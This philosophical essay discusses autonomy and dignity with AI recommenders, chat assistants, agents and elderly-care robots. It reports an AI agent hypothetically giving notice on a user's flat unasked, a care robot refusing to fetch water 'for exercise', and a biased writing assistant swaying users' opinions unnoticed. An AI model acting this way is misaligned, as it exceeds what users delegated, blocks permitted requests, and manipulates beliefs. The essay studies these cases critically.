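Recommender systems usually track what people click on, so they can miss the desires people want to have. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of a gaming addict who is trying to stop while a recommender keeps showing him the latest games. An option such as "do not show me this kind of content" would help. If he chooses it and the platform stops showing him games, the platform is carrying out his decision rather than being paternalistic.

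Hiding the games without asking him would be paternalistic. The authors take four conditions for justified paternalism from the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp: without interference, the person would suffer a substantial and preventable harm or lose a benefit; the interference is highly likely to prevent this; its likely benefits outweigh its risks; and it is the least restrictive way to secure those benefits.

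Suppose the man games through the night and is about to lose his job. The harm is substantial, but hiding games on one platform is not highly likely to prevent it, because he can go to another. To find addicts, the platform would have to watch all its customers closely, and it would mistake some keen players for addicts. These risks might still be worth taking if the benefit were large enough. But the platform could offer him a switch that turns off game recommendations, which is much less restrictive, so the hidden block is hard to justify.

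The conditions for paternalism cannot justify a platform continuing to show him games, because it isn't acting for his benefit. Sahlgren and Laitinen class recommenders as manipulative if their makers optimise them for engagement to the point of promoting addiction.

### Two narrower accounts

The philosopher Carina Prunkl (2024) distinguishes two main dimensions of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and beliefs are her own rather than the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. A voter whose political views come from hidden manipulation lacks it. Agency means that a person can put her decisions into effect and has meaningful options to choose from, so a voter who knows how she wants to vote but cannot reach a polling station lacks agency. Prunkl thinks policy documents often confuse these two problems, which need different remedies.

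Prunkl's division is easier to use than six dimensions, and it deals well with people who adapt their wishes to what is on offer. If a recommender shows a teenager only one kind of music for years, she may come to want nothing else. She gets what she wants, but it is unclear how far the want is her own. Respect from others fits less easily into the division. A clerk who talks to a disabled man's companion instead of to him disrespects him, but may leave his values and options unchanged. Prunkl mentions social standing as a further dimension but does not develop it, whereas it is near the centre of Laitinen's theory of recognition.

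Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, focus on autonomy in particular areas of skill, such as diagnosing patients. Autonomy in such an area requires both competence and values that the person has formed authentically. They see AI that fails without warning signs as a threat to competence. Pilots learn what each indicator light means, but a doctor often can't tell when a case is beyond a diagnostic system's capabilities, so she doesn't know when to stop trusting the system. Skills can also fail to develop. In one study they discuss, students who had AI prompts gave good feedback on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the prompts stopped.

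Their evidence on values is more troubling for Laitinen and Sahlgren. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a biased writing assistant. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, tended to follow its bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it did not. The researchers had chosen this bias, but a developer may not know how its assistant is biased, and then the developer cannot declare the influence even if a user asks.

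Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in values can be authentic only if the person is in principle able to become aware of it. This condition may be too weak to help much, since almost anyone could in principle notice such a change. If it requires people to notice in practice, it may be too strong, since people pick up values from their friends all the time without noticing.

The practical proposals from Buijsman and colleagues are more useful. Designers can add a warning for cases unlike those in the system's training data, or give people and machines separate tasks. In one breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could send a patient for more tests. The radiologist kept practising her skill, and the screening became more sensitive. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that some losses of skill do not matter. A programmer who can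 no longer write certain code unaided may be better off if she produces better programs with AI.

### Chat assistants and agents

Laitinen and Sahlgren wrote mainly about recommenders and decision systems. People mostly encounter these systems without asking for their judgement, but users often ask chat assistants for theirs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk.

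Some users asked the assistant to write complete messages to partners or relatives, sent them and regretted it. One phrase the study reports is "it wasn't me". The assistant's conduct is hard to classify as disrespect, because it hid nothing, removed no options and did what the user wanted. By Laitinen and Sahlgren's criteria for delegation, the user's decision to delegate the message may even have been autonomous.

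Their model works better if one looks at what people delegate. Asking for help with the wording of a break-up message is like asking a friend to read it through. But someone who asks whether to break up, and acts on the answer without thinking, gives up a decision that matters far more than what to eat that week. Sharma and colleagues similarly count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values.

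It is harder to say how the assistant should behave. Refusing to write the message would treat an adult as unable to run her own relationships, but writing whatever she asks for may help her send something she doesn't mean. Asking her what she wants to say interferes little and would often be enough. But users may not reward it. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got more approval from users than average, so a company that trained its assistant on approval alone could make the problem worse, as optimizing for clicks could for the gaming addict.

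*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests six behaviours that support human agency, found low to moderate support among chat assistants. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. A single total would have hidden this weakness, which is a good reason to treat the dimensions of autonomy separately.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have much more functional autonomy than the systems of 2021. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users were more willing to let the agent work without approval for each step, and some let it run for over forty minutes, but experienced users also interrupted it more often. This fits the idea, which Laitinen and Sahlgren take from Luciano Floridi and colleagues, that people should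 keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves.

That power is only useful if the user can tell when to step in. Suppose a woman asks an agent to organise her move, and it gives notice on her flat before she has signed a lease on the new one. She delegated the paperwork, but she may not have realised that this decision was part of it. An agent that respected her autonomy, in Laitinen and Sahlgren's sense, would have asked her first. Because their approach starts from everyone the machine affects, it also covers her landlord, who never agreed to deal with an agent.

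## Dignity and autonomy in robotic care of older people

Laitinen worked on care robots mainly through ROSE (Robots and the Future of Welfare Services), a Finnish project on whether robots could help look after an ageing population. The project ran from 1 May 2015 to 31 March 2021, according to the *ROSE* page of Laurea, a participating institution. The Strategic Research Council at the Academy of Finland funded it, and Ville Kyrki, a professor at Aalto University, led the six research bodies involved. Tampere University's *ROSE* page lists Laitinen as research director for philosophy. He also contributed to the opening report, *Robotit ja hyvinvointipalvelujen tulevaisuus* ("Robots and the future of welfare services"; Kyrki, Coco and colleagues, 2016).

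Other members of the project tested machines. Tampere University's *Roadmap on care robots sets the direction for technology development* (2021) mentions hospital delivery robots, remote-controlled robots and exoskeletons, frames that nurses wear to make lifting easier. One nurse feared that looking like a robot would disturb her contact with the patient. According to the Academy of Finland's *Robots and the Future of Welfare Services (ROSE)*, the researchers concluded that the technology was still immature in many respects for older people's services. So Laitinen and his co-authors were often writing about machines that care homes did not yet have.

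### Inalienable and realized dignity

In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) explain how people can be right to say both that nobody can lose their human dignity and that bad care robs people of it. Inalienable dignity is the equal moral standing that each person has however others treat them, and it places demands on everyone else. Realized dignity is the degree to which conduct, treatment and living conditions meet those demands. If staff leave a man lying in wet sheets all morning, his realized dignity is low, but his inalienable dignity is intact, which is why they wrong him.

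In *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey had already described several versions of this distinction, but she assessed robots by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that a person needs for a life worthy of human dignity. Laitinen and his co-authors start from recognition instead. A machine that helps a woman reach the bathroom extends what she can do, whatever anyone thinks of her. In a theory of recognition, it also matters whether anyone cares how she feels about needing the help.

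Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2016), in *Social robotics, elderly care, and human dignity*, began with the needs for respect, esteem and love, and already separated the two aspects of dignity. They named three places where dignity is realized: a person's own conduct, treatment by others, and living conditions. Dignity can be realized in any one of these without the others. For example, a resident may stay courteous while in pain, a nurse may knock before entering his room, and the building may have a bathroom wide enough for his wheelchair.

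The 2019 paper looks more closely at what others should recognize in a person, namely vulnerability, agency and an inner life of thoughts and feelings. It also compares three kinds of robotic care. In robot-based care, the robot itself interacts with the older person, for example by bringing her a drink. In robot-assisted care, people provide the care using robots, as when a nurse operates a lifting machine. In teleoperated care, a person controls the robot from a distance and may talk to the patient through it. In all three, dignity gives people duties and sets ought-to-be norms for the machines.

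Laitinen and his co-authors assume that all human persons have inalienable dignity, and do not defend a theory of its basis. The assumption matters in elderly care because Laitinen's own theory bases moral claims on capacities that dementia destroys. He tentatively suggests that having once had these capacities might be enough, which would cover most care-home residents.

### The woman with the robot seal

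Sharkey's paper opens with an old woman sitting alone in sheltered housing, stroking a robot seal. She has had no human visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her a tray of food, tries to talk about the weather, encourages her to eat it all and leaves. She sighs and complies, then goes back to the seal and tells it that at least it gives her life some meaning.

The robots meet some of her needs, since she has food and seems to be safe. They do little for her agency, because the only thing she does at anyone's suggestion is finish a meal she doesn't want. Her inner life gets the least attention, since only a machine is there to respond when she says something important about her life. Her flat may be decent and her own conduct is dignified, so her realized dignity mostly lacks proper treatment by others. Her inalienable dignity has not changed, so she still has a claim against the people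 who arranged her care to be treated better.

If a nurse were speaking through the humanoid robot that brought the meal, the chat about the weather would be a conversation with another person, though the nurse still couldn't take the woman's hand. Laitinen and colleagues mention a pilot study in which a nurse used a remote-controlled robot with a stethoscope to examine older adults. The patients felt as if the nurse were present, but the nurses were frustrated that they could not touch the patients. In robot-assisted care, a machine might bring the trays as far as the corridor, leaving the nurse time to sit with the woman while she ate.

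### Why robot-based care alone is neglect

Laitinen and colleagues hold that robot-based care on its own amounts to neglect, even if the robot never injures anyone. They begin with the nursing scholar Patricia Benner's account of the skills nurses need, which include responding to each older person as an individual, justifying and learning from their own decisions, and being able to love and be loved. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone could program all this into a robot. A robot might still take care *of* someone by taking temperatures, giving out medicine and helping with washing, but caring *about* someone requires empathy, which the authors did not expect robots to have in the foreseeable future. Since people need others to care about them, someone who receives only robot-based care goes without something that others owe her.

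The authors allow that a lack of human contact in a person's care may not matter much if she has plenty of it elsewhere. A woman whose sister comes for lunch every day might reasonably be happy for a robot to help her dress. On this view, whether robot-based care is neglect depends on the rest of the person's life.

The exception deals with company, but a nurse provides more than company. The authors note that nurses are better than robots at seeing discomfort in a patient's face and movements, even when she cannot express it in words. If the sister leaves at two and a robot washes the woman at six, nobody sees her wince. The exception is therefore safer for people who can complain and make sure someone hears them.

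Laitinen and colleagues also reply that many residents are lonely already. Without robots, the woman in the story might sit alone without even the seal, while a nurse hurried in and out with the tray. Sharkey gives examples of worse human care. In one British care home, a hidden camera filmed staff slapping a resident with Alzheimer's disease. A man with dementia saw 106 different carers in the year before he died. A robot does not lose its temper, and Laitinen and colleagues suggest that it could keep track of which resident needs an inhaler in the evening and which will drink only from a glass.

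This shows that a robot could improve on bad care, but not that the resulting care would be good enough. By the authors' own standard, realized dignity depends on what a person is owed, and the present state of care homes does not reduce what they are owed. A hurried nurse may also stay longer on a quiet day or notice that the woman has been crying. A manager who replaced the nurse with a robot would remove that possibility.

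### Alice and Paro

Older people also want to be useful. Laitinen and colleagues are therefore interested in Alice, a robot that looks like a girl and asks for help with tasks such as opening a window. The person gets up to help and may feel needed. Some older users became emotionally attached to Alice.

Alice is a robot and does not need fresh air. If a man opens the window because he thinks he is helping her, his pride rests on a mistake, and any thanks she gives him express no gratitude. The exercise may still do him good. The authors prefer a team of people and robots to a robot alone, because using a robot alone may involve deception that is inconsistent with his dignity. But adding a nurse does not remove the deception if she goes along with it. It would be better to find him something useful to do, so that any esteem he receives for it is deserved. The authors suggest that a resident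 who can operate a robot could use it to help other residents, and that older people could train AI systems to deal with the problems of old age.

The seal in Sharkey's story resembles Paro, a therapeutic robot mainly for people with dementia. In *The Paro seal robot*, Sharkey and Wood describe how it cries out and responds to being stroked or hit. They also discuss the objections that it deceives and infantilises vulnerable people and could reduce their social contact. Laitinen and colleagues cite a nursing-home study by Niemelä and two other researchers. Caregivers in the study valued Paro because residents with dementia liked it and wanted to look after it, which gave the residents something to do besides receiving care. The caregivers did not mind whether a resident took Paro for a robot, a seal or a baby.

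The caregivers had a practical reason for this, since their training encourages them to accept how a resident sees things. Correcting a woman every time she calls the seal a baby might only upset her. But telling her that the baby needs her goes further than not correcting her. Paro can also bring people together by giving residents and staff something to talk about, but in Sharkey's story the seal is the only company the woman has.

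### Independence and the sense of autonomy

Needing help does not by itself make a person less autonomous. Laitinen and colleagues take this point from George Agich, a philosopher who has written on long-term care. An independent person makes decisions and carries them out alone, while an autonomous person makes decisions but may need others to carry them out. One resident whom Pirhonen interviewed could not move around by herself, but she stayed in charge of her closets by telling a visiting friend how to arrange them. In principle, a robot could follow her instructions instead, but she would then miss her friend's visit.

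The distinction also shows how a helpful robot can go wrong by promoting a user's independence while reducing their autonomy. In the study *Can a service robot which supports independent living*, participants saw a tension between obeying every command and trying to preserve the user's abilities. For example, a robot might refuse to bring a man a glass of water and tell him to fetch it himself because he needs the exercise. The refusal would be easier to defend if he had asked the robot the week before to keep him walking.

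Laitinen co-wrote *Could robots strengthen the sense of autonomy of older people* with three others (Pirhonen, Melkas and colleagues, 2019), and it appeared in print in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2020. The article draws on fieldwork Pirhonen did in 2013 and 2014 at an assisted living facility in southern Finland, where 114 people lived in eight group homes. He spent 165 hours there over two months, talking to residents, taking them outside and helping them eat. He then interviewed ten residents whom staff considered fit enough to take part.

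The facility had no care robots, and Pirhonen asked no questions about them. Robots came up later, when a philosopher and two technology researchers joined him to go through the material. They compared what residents had said about their autonomy with the existing literature on robots. The study can therefore only suggest where a robot might help.

The authors describe three sources of a sense of autonomy, one of which is interaction with other people. When relatives brought residents cigarettes or took them for a walk, the residents felt less dependent on the staff. A robot wheelchair could make such outings easier, and a video robot could keep distant relatives in touch.

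The coping-based sense comes from adjusting to lost abilities. A woman referred to as Helena could no longer use her legs. She said she could move freely in her wheelchair, although a nurse had to open her door for her when she came back from meals. She had lowered her standard for moving freely. A robot that opened the door would let her meet her old standard again.

The potential-based sense comes from things residents could do but have not done yet. Helena had the right to cheap taxi rides and said she could visit friends around town whenever she liked. Another resident, Hanna, had a mobile phone for calling her son but had not called him in eight months. The authors think such possibilities sustain hope, and that robots could create more of them.

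In all three cases, a person can feel autonomous without being so, as the authors recognize. Helena is satisfied, but that does not enable her to open her door. If she believed that she could use an exoskeleton in the cupboard whenever she wanted, it might give her hope even if it were broken. She would feel more autonomous but have no more control over her life. So a questionnaire showing that residents feel autonomous would not be enough to show that a robot had made them more autonomous.

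Laitinen and his co-authors also separate autonomy from dignity. A person whose autonomy declines at the end of life does not lose any dignity, so she has less reason to pretend that she can still do everything. The distinction also bears on a complaint by the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, whom Sharkey discusses, that dignity means nothing more than respect for persons and their autonomy. Staff who talk across a man with advanced dementia as though he were not there can fail to respect his dignity even when he has no decision to make.

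The study is considerably limited because it covers one facility in one country and its interviews excluded residents with the most severe cognitive problems. The authors accept that most people in assisted living have dementia and that the vast majority will eventually be unable to use robots themselves. They also warn that robots may collect information without a resident understanding it, and that constant reminders and health advice could make people feel patronized.

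### "It depends"

Laitinen and colleagues sum up their 2019 findings as "it depends". Each kind of robotic care can help or harm dignity, and they expect the balance to depend on institutions and culture. A care-home manager could fairly object that this is true of almost any equipment. Laitinen and colleagues say their aim was to distinguish the possible effects, not to measure them.

The paper is more definite than their conclusion suggests. They reject robot-based care as a person's only source of human contact, prefer robots that work alongside staff, and want residents to have a say in whether their home introduces robots. A manager could use these positions to rule out some purchases. In *Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people* (2018), Laitinen and Pirhonen give a longer list of what should be recognized in care, starting with the fact that a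 person exists.

These distinctions help least when the demands conflict. Suppose a man with unsteady legs wants to walk to the garden, and a robot could stop him at the door. Stopping him restricts his agency, but letting him go may end in a broken hip. The authors say that there can be too much safety as well as too much risk, but they don't explain how to balance the two. The conditions for paternalism that Laitinen later discussed with Sahlgren would give the manager more guidance. They favour the least restrictive measure that works, so the robot should walk beside the man if this is enough to prevent a fall.

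Robert Sparrow goes further in *Robots in aged care*, examining the institutions that are supposed to determine how robots affect care. He argues that, given the economics of the sector, robots will most likely threaten recognition and respect, even if their engineers don't intend this. He is also wary of relying on residents' consent, because other people shape their options. His argument about robots' effects is a forecast, so it does not count against a home that buys robots and keeps all its nurses, but it does put the burden on the manager to explain why her home will be different.

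*The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* proposes a more definite rule, that when people normally do something alone to preserve their dignity, such as using the toilet, they will usually prefer a robot's help to a person's. A manager can start from this rule, but a woman who is afraid of falling may still want a nurse's arm, and she should be able to choose.

### Evidence from trials

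Researchers have tested robots' effect on loneliness more than most of the other possibilities. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants. Loneliness fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, which they consider a large effect, and it fell more in institutions than among people living at home. But 11 of the studies had no control group, and the authors found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. They also say nobody knows whether the benefit lasts once the robot is no longer new.

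*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomized trial with lonely older people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half of them received a small talking robot for four weeks. Trained operators read the participants' messages and wrote the robot's spoken replies, while some greetings, quizzes and reminders were automatic. Among the 68 people who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points was less than half of the seven that the researchers, when planning the trial, had assumed would be meaningful.

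This was close to teleoperated care, so it provides little evidence about robots that work alone. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to automated robots too, but they also report that participants found the conversations more authentic because people had written the replies. A 90-year-old woman said they were like talking to a person, which was partly true, although the person changed between shifts. The participants were also physically and mentally independent, unlike most people in assisted living.

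A robot might relieve someone's feeling of loneliness without changing how other people treat them. In the Tokyo trial, participants with and without the robot had contact with friends and relatives about 37 times a month, both before and after. The robot did not noticeably increase or reduce this contact. The lack of a reduction is some reassurance for those who share Sharkey's worry, but four weeks is a short time for a family to change its habits.

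Neither study tested whether nurses who spend less time lifting and carrying will spend more time with residents, which is the main hope for robot-assisted care. To find out, researchers would have to record what nurses do with the time robots save, and whether the home still employs as many nurses a year later.
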